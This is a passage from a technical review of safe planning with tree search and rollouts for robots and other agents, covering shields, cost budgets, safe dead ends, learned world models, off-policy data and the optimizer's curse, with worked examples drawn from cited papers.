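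In one test, a simulated robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden rectangle. It never entered the rectangle in 70 trials under either the penalty method or the method that prunes and repairs. But the penalty method drove the robot as far from the rectangle as possible, so it never reached the exit. The penalty method's average total reward was −46,500, compared with −28,086 for the method that prunes and repairs.

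Enforcing a limit only at the root causes a related problem, because the plan then doesn't account for the agent enforcing the limit again at its next decision. Zhitnikov and Indelman apply the constraint at every node, so the simulated agent faces the same restriction as the real one.

The safety guarantee covers only the outcomes sampled so far. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster, 15 samples will miss it 86% of the time. To reduce this risk, the search also checks the belief after the action but before the next observation, which averages over all possible observations, including those it hasn't sampled.

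This extra check made the method much safer in a task where a robot had to push a puck towards a goal while keeping itself and the puck away from the edges. With δ = 0.7, one version of the method completed 70% of its 20 trials safely with the check and 30% without it. The puck reached the goal in 80% of trials with the check and 90% without it.

In another test, with only 15 simulations per decision, the penalty method had 16 collisions in 70 trials and the pruning method had none. But the pruning method's average reward was lower, at −115 compared with −76, so this test doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that its method consistently finds better actions in terms of the objective.

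Pruning can also leave the agent with no actions to choose from. In a map full of small obstacles, one version of the search pruned every action, including standing still, because it carried forward some particles that were already inside obstacles. Zhitnikov and Indelman fix this by discarding these particles before simulating the next action, since a robot that is still working can't have crashed.

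Discarding unsafe branches is reasonable when estimating how risky the next step is for a robot that has survived so far. It would bias an estimate of reward, so the search keeps a second, complete belief for that. Discarding them also doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip. With the remedy in place and δ = 0.8, the robot still collided in 18 of 50 trials.

### Budgets of expected cost

Some rules limit a total instead of forbidding individual states. They might limit how many sensor measurements a rover takes or how much a vehicle wears its brakes. The search can reject an action if the total so far, plus what the agent will probably add later, exceeds the limit.

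Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, add such a test to Monte Carlo tree search. When the search reaches a new state after t steps, it considers each available action as follows:

1. It adds up the discounted costs on the path from the root.
2. A group of neural networks, trained in advance, predicts the cost of taking the action and continuing from there.
3. If the networks disagree too much, the search ignores their prediction and keeps the action.
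4. Otherwise, it prunes the action if the costs so far plus the discounted prediction exceed the budget.

In symbols, the search prunes action a if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a)>\hat c$$

where c_k is the cost at step k, Q̂_c is the predicted cost and ĉ is the budget. With a budget of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.5 already spent after five steps, the search prunes an action with a predicted cost of 0.7, because the total is 1.04. It keeps one with a predicted cost of 0.6, which brings the total to 0.96.

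Discounting makes later costs count less. In the paper's rover task, each measurement costs 1 and the budget is 1, so a measurement at the first step uses the whole budget. After 14 steps, the rover can take two measurements in a row at a total discounted cost of 0.95. Discounting costs this way makes little sense if the budget represents something like battery charge.

A limit on expected cost can also allow a rare disaster. A 1% chance of a cost of 50 has the same expected cost as a certain cost of 0.5, and both fit within a budget of 1. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise limits on the average because one unlikely observation can leave the agent in an extremely unsafe position while the average remains acceptable.

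C-MCTS learns its predictions from a more accurate simulator than the one it uses for planning. This helped in a grid world where wind sometimes pushed the agent into forbidden squares. The planning simulator had no wind, but the training simulator pushed the agent with a probability of 25%, close to the true 30%. Over 100 episodes, C-MCTS had no violations, while CC-MCP, an older method that adjusts a cost penalty during the search, had a violation rate of 11%. CC-MCP ran about a million simulations per decision and C-MCTS ran 512. However, CC-MCP had no access to the training simulator, so the result mainly shows the value of knowing about the wind.

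C-MCTS is less strict than it may seem, for two reasons. First, it keeps an action when the networks disagree, so unfamiliar actions stay in the tree, whereas Bastani's recovery check rejects an action unless the simulation confirms a way back to safety. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set the disagreement threshold for C-MCTS so low that the search ignored most predictions, the average cost exceeded the budget. Second, C-MCTS applies the budget test only when it adds actions to the tree. It estimates the reward from there with ordinary rollouts, so part of an action's score can still come from behaviour that would break the budget.

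### Safe dead ends

An agent can respect every limit and still fail at its task. When Zhitnikov and Indelman raised δ to 1 in the puck task, all 20 trials were safe, but the puck never reached the goal.

Nguyen and colleagues call an action a *safe dead end* if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. Their method, VICS, starts from a formula that makes safe completion part of an action's score. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy assigns to action a, R(a) and C(a) the immediate reward and cost, and β and λ the weights given to reward and cost. The ideal score is proportional to

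$$\pi(a)\,e^{\beta R(a)-\lambda C(a)}\,Z(a)$$

with

$$Z(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{safe and complete}\}\;e^{\beta R_{\text{later}}-\lambda C_{\text{later}}}\;\middle|\;a\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the future is safe and completes the task, and 0 otherwise. If β and λ are both zero, Z is the probability of safe completion.

Failed futures add nothing to Z but still count in the average, so Z avoids survivor bias. If one future in four succeeds, Z is 0.25, whereas deleting the failures before averaging would give 1.

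Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the *support* of Z, which is whether it is above zero, from its *magnitude*, which is how large it is. They illustrate the difference with four actions, here with β and λ set to zero:

| Action | Policy's probability | Passes the immediate check? | Probability of safe completion | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | No | 0 | 0 |
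| Safe dead end | 8/27 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Viable, but likely to fail | 2/27 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Viable and reliable | 1/27 | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

Under the policy alone, the shortcut is the most probable action. The immediate check removes it, which leaves the dead end as the most probable. Checking support removes the dead end too, but the most probable remaining action is the one that usually fails. The reliable action ranks first only when the score uses the magnitude of Z.

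With β and λ at zero, the final score is the probability that the policy would have taken the action, given that the task ended safely, so it still depends on the policy's preferences. If the policy were five times as likely to choose the unreliable action as the reliable one, the unreliable action would score higher despite failing three times out of four. A Z of zero applies only to this policy, and another controller might still finish the task from the same state.

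### VICS in simulated homes

Calculating Z exactly would take far too many simulations for a working robot. The main version of the method, VICS-G, runs no simulations. It uses the policy's proposed action unless that action repeats a move that failed or was linked to a collision, ends the task prematurely, or breaks an explicit rule. In those cases, it compares the proposed action with the policy's 12 most probable ones.

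VICS-G scores actions by the policy's preference, a measure of immediate risk, and a small correction that stands in for Z. The correction favours turning and moving forward over moving backward, and penalises actions that the robot has recently repeated or that have just failed. It could plausibly help a robot get unstuck, but it doesn't estimate the probability of safe completion. VICS-G also misses any dead end that triggers none of its alarms.

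Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks in which a robot picks up, finds or fetches objects. They used two versions of the policy, a standard one and one with additional safety training. They mainly compared it with RCD, which uses only the policy's preference and the immediate risk. They ran each method for 160 to 200 episodes in each setting.

| Task and policy | Success: policy alone | Success: RCD | Success: VICS-G | Cost: policy alone | Cost: RCD | Cost: VICS-G |
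|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 89.4% | 77.5% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find, standard | 78.0% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Fetch, standard | 48.8% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

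VICS-G reduced the average safety cost in all six settings, by 1.9% to 57.5%, and its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's. RCD had the lowest cost in all six, but it completed fewer tasks and its episodes were 4 to 38 steps shorter on average.

RCD's scoring rule probably explains why it stops early. After a collision, the rule penalizes every movement but not the action that ends the task, so ending the task becomes relatively attractive. VICS-G uses the same measure of risk but blocks premature endings. RCD's reduction in cost is not simply proportional to its shorter episodes. On the standard "find" task, it took 23% fewer steps than the policy but had 88% less cost. It may have moved more safely, or ended the episodes in which a stuck robot would have kept colliding.

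VICS-S, a version with hand-written rules for each task, had mixed results. On the standard fetch task, it raised success to 52.3% and cut the cost by 46%. With the safety-trained policy, it had the highest success rate, 58.7%, but its cost was 38% higher than that of the policy alone.

The evidence for the correction that stands in for Z is much weaker than the evidence for the whole system. Nguyen and colleagues compared VICS-G with the same program without the correction. The correction lowered average cost in four of the six settings, but the 95% intervals for the differences in cost and violations all included zero. On the standard "find" task, it reduced success by 3 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 6). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the alarms, the filters and the penalties for repeating failed moves.

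They also tested whether VICS-G does better when it knows how the robot's last command turned out. With random errors in the size of each movement, the average cost was 3.64 with this information and 4.03 without it, but the interval for the difference again included zero. Without the errors, cost was higher with the information.

### Four simulated continuations

Another version, VICS-R, uses rollouts to estimate the chance of safe completion. It does this at most once per episode, within the first 16 steps, when VICS-G would have accepted the policy's action. It compares that action with up to two alternatives, simulates four continuations of each to the end of the episode, and picks the action with the largest number of safe completions. VICS-G then chooses actions for the rest of the episode.

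On 172 fetch tasks with the safety-trained policy, the share completed without any safety cost rose from 27.91% (48 tasks) to 30.23% (52 tasks), but the increase isn't statistically significant (p = 0.344). Overall success stayed at 58.72%, and the average cost fell by 3.6%.

The gain looks even smaller against the comparators, because the policy alone and RCD each completed 49 tasks without cost, one more than VICS-G. RCD completed far fewer tasks overall (40.12%), but most of the tasks it lost were ones the policy would have completed unsafely. In the test with movement errors, however, RCD completed fewer tasks without violations than the policy did (23.1% versus 28.6%).

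Four continuations are too few to tell a dead end from a difficult but viable route. An action with a 20% chance of safe completion has a 41% chance of failing in all four. Nguyen and colleagues also derive how many continuations are enough to find the best action under their ideal score. For three equally probable candidates with completion probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, their formula requires about 1,850 continuations each to be 95% sure. Fewer would often be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

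## Whose behaviour the simulation assumes

A rollout scores an action by assuming that the base policy makes every later choice. The agent's actual behaviour, the *executed policy*, also includes the effects of search, the shield and later retraining, so its later choices may differ. If they do, the score describes a future that won't happen, even if the simulator models the physics exactly.

### When training changes the policy

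This is why Zhao's train controller, SSA-DRL, ends its search trees at the next policy update. Suppose the shield rejects a command at step 3, and the next update comes at step 5. A tree that extended to step 6 would use the current network to choose the command for that step, but the train would by then be following the updated network.

As a result, the depth of the search depends on how many steps remain before the next training update, not on the danger ahead. With updates every five steps, a rejection at step 5 triggers a search five levels deep, while one at step 9 triggers a search of only one level. If two safe commands earn the same reward for three steps and differ on the fourth, the search can distinguish them at steps 5 and 6 but not at steps 7, 8 and 9.

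This looks like a poor trade-off. Zhao's learning rate is 0.00001, and with the optimiser used, one update changes each network weight by roughly that amount, so a network one update old should give almost the same command as the new one. Training also adds random noise to the commands, so even a five-step tree can't predict them exactly. Stopping at the update counts the rest of the trip as zero. Continuing with a slightly outdated policy would probably have given better scores.

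Stopping makes more sense if an update changes the policy a lot, but in that case it is simpler to postpone the update until the trip ends. After training there are no updates, so there is no reason for the limit.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) studies decisions where information improves with time but opportunities expire. It keeps the policy frozen while the agent searches, which avoids Zhao's problem. However, the agent searches again after every action, and its rollouts don't include these later searches.

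### When the agent will search again

Suppose a robot can take route R or route S. Route R leads to a junction where the base policy often turns the wrong way, though a new search at the junction would usually find the right turn. Route S has no such junction. The probabilities of a safe trip, which are invented, are:

| Route | Base policy continues alone | Agent searches again |
|---|---|---|
| R | 70% | 99% |
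| S | 90% | 90% |

A plain rollout search compares 70% with 90% and picks S, but the robot would have been nine percentage points safer on R.

This error only makes the robot cautious. The search raises the chance of a safe trip from 70% to 90% if the base policy would have taken R, and changes nothing if it would have taken S. The robot therefore does no worse than the base policy, and its trip is as safe as the search predicted.

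The proof for consistent and monotonic trees shows that this holds generally when the simulator and leaf values are exact. Sengupta (2026) proves the same in *Depth or Description?* for agents that can ask questions before they act but incur a penalty for asking. The theorem doesn't cover approximate values, interrupted searches or tasks that require a fixed number of questions.

An example from Bertsekas shows how small the difference between forecast and result can be. A controller tries to bring a number x to zero. Each step it chooses u, pays x² + ru², and x becomes x + bu. The base policy is the best one for b = 2 and r = 0.5, but b then changes. The simulator uses the new value of b, while the base policy stays as it was. For b = 1 and a starting value of x = 1, the total costs work out as follows:

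| Behaviour | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Base policy throughout | 1.580 |
| The search's forecast: one new action, then the base policy | 1.380 |
| Searching at every step | 1.368 |
| Best possible | 1.366 |

The forecast is slightly too pessimistic, and the agent ends up very close to the best possible cost even though its rollouts follow an outdated policy.

Caution can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. In a problem from Sengupta, the agent is asked whether two hidden bits differ. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and giving no answer earns 0. The agent may first ask up to two questions and loses c for each, so asking for both bits and then answering correctly earns 1 − 2c. One of the available questions is irrelevant and has four possible answers. The base policy always prefers the question that reveals the most information, relevant or not, and stops if that question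 isn't worth losing c.

One bit alone gives no information about the answer. After a rollout asks for one bit, the base policy evaluates the irrelevant question next, finds it worthless and stops. Every first question therefore appears to lose c, so the agent asks nothing and earns 0. With c = 0.1, it misses a gain of 0.8. If the agent had asked for one bit anyway, a new search would have found that the other bit determines the answer. Searching two questions deep from the start also finds the plan to ask for both bits.

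### When the tree is too optimistic

A tree search that tries several actions at later nodes can make the opposite mistake, because it assumes the agent will find the best of those actions again when it reaches those nodes. In the game with states A and C, uneven pruning broke this assumption.

A time limit can also make real behaviour differ from the simulated behaviour. Suppose the tree searches at the junction on route R and gives the route a score of 99%. In real operation, the search finishes in time on only half of the trips, and the base policy chooses the turn on the rest. Route R is then safe 84.5% of the time, which makes S the better choice. R is better only if the search finishes in time on at least 69% of trips.

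The tree's estimates are also too optimistic if the simulated agent has information that the real one won't have, such as the position of a hidden obstacle. A designer can reduce these errors by giving the simulated agent the same time limit, sensors and shield as the real one.

A higher forecast doesn't always mean a better result. Sengupta constructs a problem in which an agent must ask four of five yes-or-no questions, with no penalty for asking, and then guess a label. A search of depth 2 scores each question as if the agent would guess after two questions, and a search of depth 3 as if it would guess after three. Both agents actually ask four questions and search again before each one.

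| Search depth | Chance of a correct guess, as forecast | Chance of a correct guess, in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24/29 | 29/29 |
| 3 | 27/29 | 28/29 |

Both searches do better than forecast, but the deeper search has the higher forecast and the worse result. A designer should therefore compare searches by running them, because their forecasts can rank them in the wrong order.

### Simulating the search itself

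A more direct solution is to let the simulated agent search too. *Solitaire* (Yan, Diaconis and colleagues, 2004) did this for a version of Klondike solitaire in which the player can see all the cards. Its method, iterated rollouts, won about twice as many games as an expert human.

Each added level of rollouts multiplies the computation. If a player has ten possible moves and a game lasts another 50 moves, plain rollouts need about 500 base-policy decisions for each real move. If the simulated player also uses rollouts for each of those decisions, the total rises to as many as 250,000, or 125 million with a third level. The forecast still isn't exact, because the real player always searches one level more than the simulated one.

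MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, uses an approach that needs less computation. It trains its policy network to copy the actions its search selects, so the policy that guides the simulation gradually comes to resemble the executed policy. But MuZero also learns its simulator from data that its own behaviour produced.

### When the world model has seen only one policy

A learned model can be accurate for one policy and useless for another. Sengupta gives a bound that explains why. Let p(· | s, a) be the true probabilities of what follows action a in state s, and p̂(· | s, a) the model's. If a policy's values always lie within a range of width B, and the model is right about the value of stopping, then the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

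$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{B}{2}\,\big\lVert p(\cdot\mid s,a_s)-\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a_s)\big\rVert_1$$

Here P(s) is the true probability that the policy reaches state s, and a_s is the action it takes there. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose B = 1 and the differences in one state add up to 0.6. This state contributes at most 0.003 to the error for a policy that reaches it 1% of the time, and at most 0.27 for a policy that reaches it 90% of the time. Data collected with the first policy would contain few visits to this state, so the model may never learn to predict it well.

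He, Moerland and colleagues measured this effect in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the learned models predicted with the real ones.

The models predicted the results of the agents' own behaviour well for a few steps, but the errors grew with the horizon. In a test of every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the cart), the errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the cart and spacecraft tasks. If a model's predictions don't show that a policy is good, searching deeper in the model won't help the agent find that policy.

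To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts, so that the results depended more on the learned model. They also stopped the policy from influencing which actions the search tried. This "free search" failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, although it worked with an exact simulator. When the policy guided the search again, the search beat the policy alone in the cart task and Lunar Lander, but by much less than it did with the exact simulator, and it didn't beat the policy in Breakout.

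The complete MuZero program, which these tests don't measure, played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. Some of that benefit may come from the value network rather than the model.

The policy's guidance helps because it keeps the search close to familiar behaviour. At each node, MuZero tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

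where Q is the estimated return, N counts the visits so far, π is the policy network's probability and c is a constant close to 1.25. Suppose two actions have equal Q, and the policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 1%. The search then visits the first action about 89 times before it tries the second once. In the cart task, He and colleagues confirmed that simulations guided in this way had smaller prediction errors.

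This protection has a drawback for safety. If the policy has never had to brake hard, the data contain no hard braking, so the model predicts its effects badly and the search rarely tries it, even though an emergency may require it.

### Adding data on untried actions

A designer can also collect data on actions the policy wouldn't choose. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) did this for a simulated robot that has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. A small network learned from 206 demonstrations both to imitate the demonstrator and to predict what each action would do.

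For the extra data, Pandya returned the simulator to every fourth recorded state, added random noise to the next eight actions and recorded the results, producing 48,104 transitions. Pandya used these only to train the network's predictions, not as examples for it to imitate.

At each step, the planner compared 256 sequences of 12 actions. One version searched around the policy's current proposal and the other around the plan left over from the previous step. The table shows the largest share of the target that the block covered during each attempt, averaged over 15 training runs with 200 starting positions each.

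| Training data | Policy alone | Search from the previous plan | Search from the policy's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 72.1% | 21.3% | 43.8% |
| With untried actions | 71.4% | 51.1% | 78.4% |

With demonstrations alone, the robot performed much worse using search than using its policy alone. The extra data raised coverage from 43.8% to 78.4% for the better version of the search, while coverage for the policy alone hardly changed.

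The usual test of a world model, predicting the results of recorded actions from unseen demonstrations, would not have revealed this, because the two models did almost equally well on it. On random actions, the typical error in the block's position after ten steps was 14.8 pixels without the extra data and 7.1 with it. The extra data also raised the correlation between the model's ranking of plans and the true ranking from 0.49 to 0.80.

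The improved search still overestimated its progress, predicting 10.9 pixels on average and achieving 1.2. When Pandya scored the same kind of proposals with the exact simulator, coverage rose by another 12.2 points. Using exact states to generate the proposals brought no detectable gain, so the planner's main weakness was how it scored plans.

Search also had no clear advantage over imitation. A network trained only to imitate reached 78.3% coverage, practically the same as the best search. The search covered more than 95% of the target more often (32.8% of trials against 23.3%), but this advantage disappeared when Pandya tuned the imitation network. The comparison slightly favours search because it observed the block after every action, while the imitation network carried out four actions at a time.

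Results were similar on a separate door-opening task. Adding noisy demonstrations raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, but imitation succeeded 98.6% of the time.

Collecting Pandya's extra data requires a simulator that can return to any recorded state, because a physical robot can't be reset that way. For a railway, a designer could collect the data in a detailed simulator, but a small learned model would then reproduce that simulator's errors in modelling the brakes.

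### Changing only what the data support

Sometimes an agent has only a fixed set of records from the old policy and cannot try anything else. For this case, Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, propose MCTS-SPIBB, a search that departs from the old policy only where the records contain enough examples.

Let N_D(s, a) be the number of times action a appears in state s in the data, and m the required minimum. If an action appears fewer than m times, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for it. All the remaining probability goes to the best of the other actions:

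$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(a\mid s) & \text{if } N_D(s,a)<m\\[4pt] 1-p(s) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest estimated return among the rest}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here π₀ is the old policy, and p(s) is its total probability of taking one of the rarely observed actions.

Suppose a train was in a certain state 100 times. It coasted 50 times, braked lightly 30 times, braked hard 15 times and accelerated 5 times, and these shares match the old policy's probabilities. With m = 20, hard braking keeps its 15% and accelerating its 5%. The search compares coasting with light braking and gives the better one the remaining 80%.

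The simulated agent follows the same rule inside the tree. In this state, it brakes hard or accelerates in 20% of the simulations. In the remaining 80%, it uses ordinary tree search to choose between the other two actions. The simulation includes the restriction the real agent will face later. Castellini and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations grows, the resulting policy approaches the best one that obeys the rule. With high probability, that best policy is at most a small, stated amount worse than the old one.

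This guarantees that the agent performs no worse than before, within a tolerance, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent satisfies safety constraints. In the example, the train still accelerates 5% of the time even if the model predicts that accelerating is dangerous, because five examples are too few to justify a change. A designer who wants to prevent this also needs a shield.

Castellini and colleagues tested MCTS-SPIBB on a small grid world and a network of seven computers, using 20 data sets of each size. With very little data (two recorded trips in the grid world and five in the network), an unrestricted method that relied on the learned model everywhere did worse than the old policy. MCTS-SPIBB matched or beat the old policy at every data size, even in its worst 15% of runs. With more data, the unrestricted method sometimes did better than MCTS-SPIBB because it could change more of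 the old policy.

The search also works on problems too large for the original algorithm, which calculates a policy for every state in advance and could handle at most 12 computers. With 35 computers, or about 34 billion possible states, MCTS-SPIBB improved on the old policy and took about 12 seconds per decision. Only about 4% of the actions had enough data to allow a change, even with a minimum of five observations, compared with 50 in the safety test on the network. The lower minimum makes the guarantee weaker for the large problems.

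### When other actors respond

Other people's choices can also make a forecast wrong. A car's planner has to predict whether another driver will let it merge. If the driver gives way 80% of the time and the simulator always predicts the most likely response, every simulated merge succeeds. If the simulator sampled the response instead, one in five simulated merges would lead to a conflict.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested how well language models predict such situations. One of their two settings was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on records of human games and also tested two GPT-6 models without fine-tuning.

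The larger Qwen3 model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, and 20.8% of the time when given only one player's orders. Accuracy in the second case rose to only 22.9% when the model was asked to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board.

Ni and colleagues then used the models as simulators. DipNet, an existing Diplomacy program, played one country for ten phases inside the language model from each of 500 starting boards. The researchers recorded its orders as a plan and replayed them in the real game engine, where DipNet also controlled the other six countries. A plan succeeded if the country ended with no fewer supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than it had at the start.

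| Model | Orders the model received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | The agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | All players' | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | The agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |

DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the engine. So without the other players' orders, the models made the plans look better than direct play, although the plans were actually much worse.

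Bad predictions of the opponents explain only part of the drop from about 83% to about 41%. The replayed orders were fixed in advance, while the opponents responded to the real board. An agent that looked at the board before each phase could have corrected some of its mistakes. Even with everyone's orders, the replayed plans did worse than direct play.

A second experiment avoided this problem because the agent chose new orders on the real board at every phase. DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders, the model predicted the board after each, and the agent played the set with the best predicted board. Considering more candidates improved results when the model's input included the opponents' orders, but brought almost no gain when it included only the agent's own.

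One cause may be that the model predicts different opponent behaviour for different candidates. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the real next board. The larger Qwen3 model still predicted a different board in 59.6% of these cases, compared with 29.4% when it was given the other players' orders. A comparison between two candidates can therefore reflect a change in the opponents' predicted behaviour rather than the merits of the orders.

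Ni and colleagues recommend planning over a range of possible responses instead of a single prediction. In a game where players submit secret orders simultaneously, the planner could also test every candidate action against the same sampled sets of opponents' orders, because opponents can't react to the agent's orders until the next phase. Drivers on the road react within seconds, so the simulated drivers have to respond differently to different actions.

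This matters more when other people have more influence on the outcome. In Ni and colleagues' other setting, the prediction market Polymarket, knowing the other traders' orders improved one model's forecasts of price direction by about 22 percentage points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order.

The opponents in the Diplomacy planning tests all followed one fixed policy, but people may learn how an agent behaves and adjust to it. If drivers discover that an automated car always brakes for them, they may give way less often, and a model trained on their earlier behaviour will then overestimate how safe it is to merge.

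## Why the best-looking branch is often overrated

A search estimates the return of each candidate action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and an action is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high. The picked action's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) quantifies this effect for decisions in general. If all the actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high on average by about 0.56 with two actions, 0.85 with three, and 1.54 with ten.

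A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) also covers actions that aren't equally good. Let v be an action's true value and v̂ its estimate. Let i be the action with the highest estimate and j the action that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_i-v_i\;\ge\;\hat v_i-v_j\;\ge\;\hat v_j-v_j$$

The first inequality holds because j is at least as good as i, and the second because i has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed action. If the estimates are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the error for the chosen action averages at least zero.

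Running more rollouts reduces random error. If the returns of individual rollouts have a standard deviation of 10, averaging 100 of them gives an estimate with a standard error of 1, and the highest estimate among ten equally good actions is 1.54 too high on average. With 10,000 rollouts per action, that excess falls to 0.15. But more rollouts don't correct errors from a faulty simulator or leaf value.

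Overrating an action doesn't lead to a worse choice if all the actions are equally good, but it can if they differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the search picks the best action 73% of the time, and the chosen action's score is too high by 0.54 on average. (The 2006 paper gives 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaces.) An inflated score also causes problems when the agent compares it with a more reliable value, such as the known return of stopping, or uses it as a training target.

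Errors that all actions share do less harm than independent errors. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the winner's score is too high only half the time and is right on average. A rollout search can use this by testing every action against the same random events, such as the same sequence of wet and dry rails.

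Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. If the true values are normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an error of standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v-m)$$

When m = 10 and τ = 1, an action with an estimate of 12 from a few rollouts (σ = 3) has a corrected value of 10.2. Another action with an estimate of 10.8 from many rollouts (σ = 0.2) has a corrected value of 10.77, so the well-tested action ranks higher. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction leaves their order unchanged and only makes the forecast more realistic. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. In a rollout search, the base policy's own value is a reasonable choice for m, but the designer still has to estimate τ and σ.

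### Averaging, maximising and taking the minimum

The same bias can arise inside the tree, depending on how a node combines the scores below it. In the braking example, coasting earned −2 and had continuations worth −1 and −5, while braking earned −3 and had one continuation left after pruning, worth −1. The last column of the table gives the average error when a node has ten equally good children with independent errors of standard deviation 1.

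| Operator | Coast | Brake | Choice | Average error over ten equal children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −4.7 | −3.9 | Brake | 0 |
| Maximum | −2.9 | −3.9 | Coast | +1.54 |
| Minimum | −6.5 | −3.9 | Brake | −1.54 |

Maximising reverses the choice because it scores coasting by its better continuation alone. Taking the minimum favours braking only because the search has deleted braking's rejected continuation. If that continuation is kept and scored as a failure worth −10, the minimum for braking is −12, and coasting is chosen instead.

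The right operator for combining the values of branches depends on what selects the branch. If chance selects it, the right operator is an average weighted by the probabilities. If the agent will select it, the maximum fits, provided that the agent can find the same action again when it gets there. The minimum fits when an opponent who wants the agent to fail will select it, or when a designer wants to plan for the worst case. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) defines a node's value using an average over the possible next states and a maximum over the agent's actions.

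Zhao's train follows its policy at each step unless the shield intervenes, so an average over the policy's continuations describes its behaviour best. The maximum would be accurate only if the train always took the continuation worth −1, but the policy is equally likely to produce the one worth −5.

Monte Carlo tree search usually averages even where the agent will choose. According to *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), this underestimates the node, because the average includes inferior moves that the search tried, while the maximum overestimates it. Programs therefore tend to average when they have few simulations and maximise when they have many. The paper proposes a compromise called the power mean:

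$$\hat V=\left(\sum_a\frac{n_a}{n}\,\hat Q_a^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n_a is the number of visits to action a, n is the total number of visits, and Q̂_a is the action's estimated return, which must be positive. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p grows the result approaches the maximum. For two equally visited actions worth 1 and 5, the result is 3 with p = 1, 3.6 with p = 2 and 4.2 with p = 4.

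Repeated maximising increases the bias. In a deterministic tree with ten actions per node, two levels have 100 leaves and three levels have 1,000. If all the leaves are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest leaf value is too high by 2.5 standard deviations in the smaller tree and 3.2 in the larger one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, uses the term *search pathology* for cases where deeper search enlarges the noise in its leaf values, but adds that this is infrequent in practice. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) likewise reports that deeper search improved play in its two games with both value functions tested, and that the more accurate function stayed ahead. Deeper search also adds real information, such as a capture that the leaf value missed, and in these games that evidently outweighed the added noise.

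### The same planner helps one agent and harms another

Chang and colleagues, whose chain example showed random search failing with a perfect simulator, also tested learned models. They compared two agents that control simulated robots. TD-MPC2 chooses its actions by searching in a learned world model. MR.Q learns a similar model but uses it only to train its internal representation of the state, and takes its actions directly from its policy network. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

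The planner works as follows:

1. It generates 512 sequences of three actions. The policy network supplies 24 of them, and the rest are random variations on the previous plan.
2. It scores each sequence by adding the three predicted rewards to a leaf value.
3. It keeps the 64 best sequences and generates new random ones around them.
4. After six rounds of scoring, it picks one of the best sequences, favouring high scores, and executes the first action.

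Each real action is thus the winner among almost 3,000 different sequences, which leaves a lot of room for selection bias.

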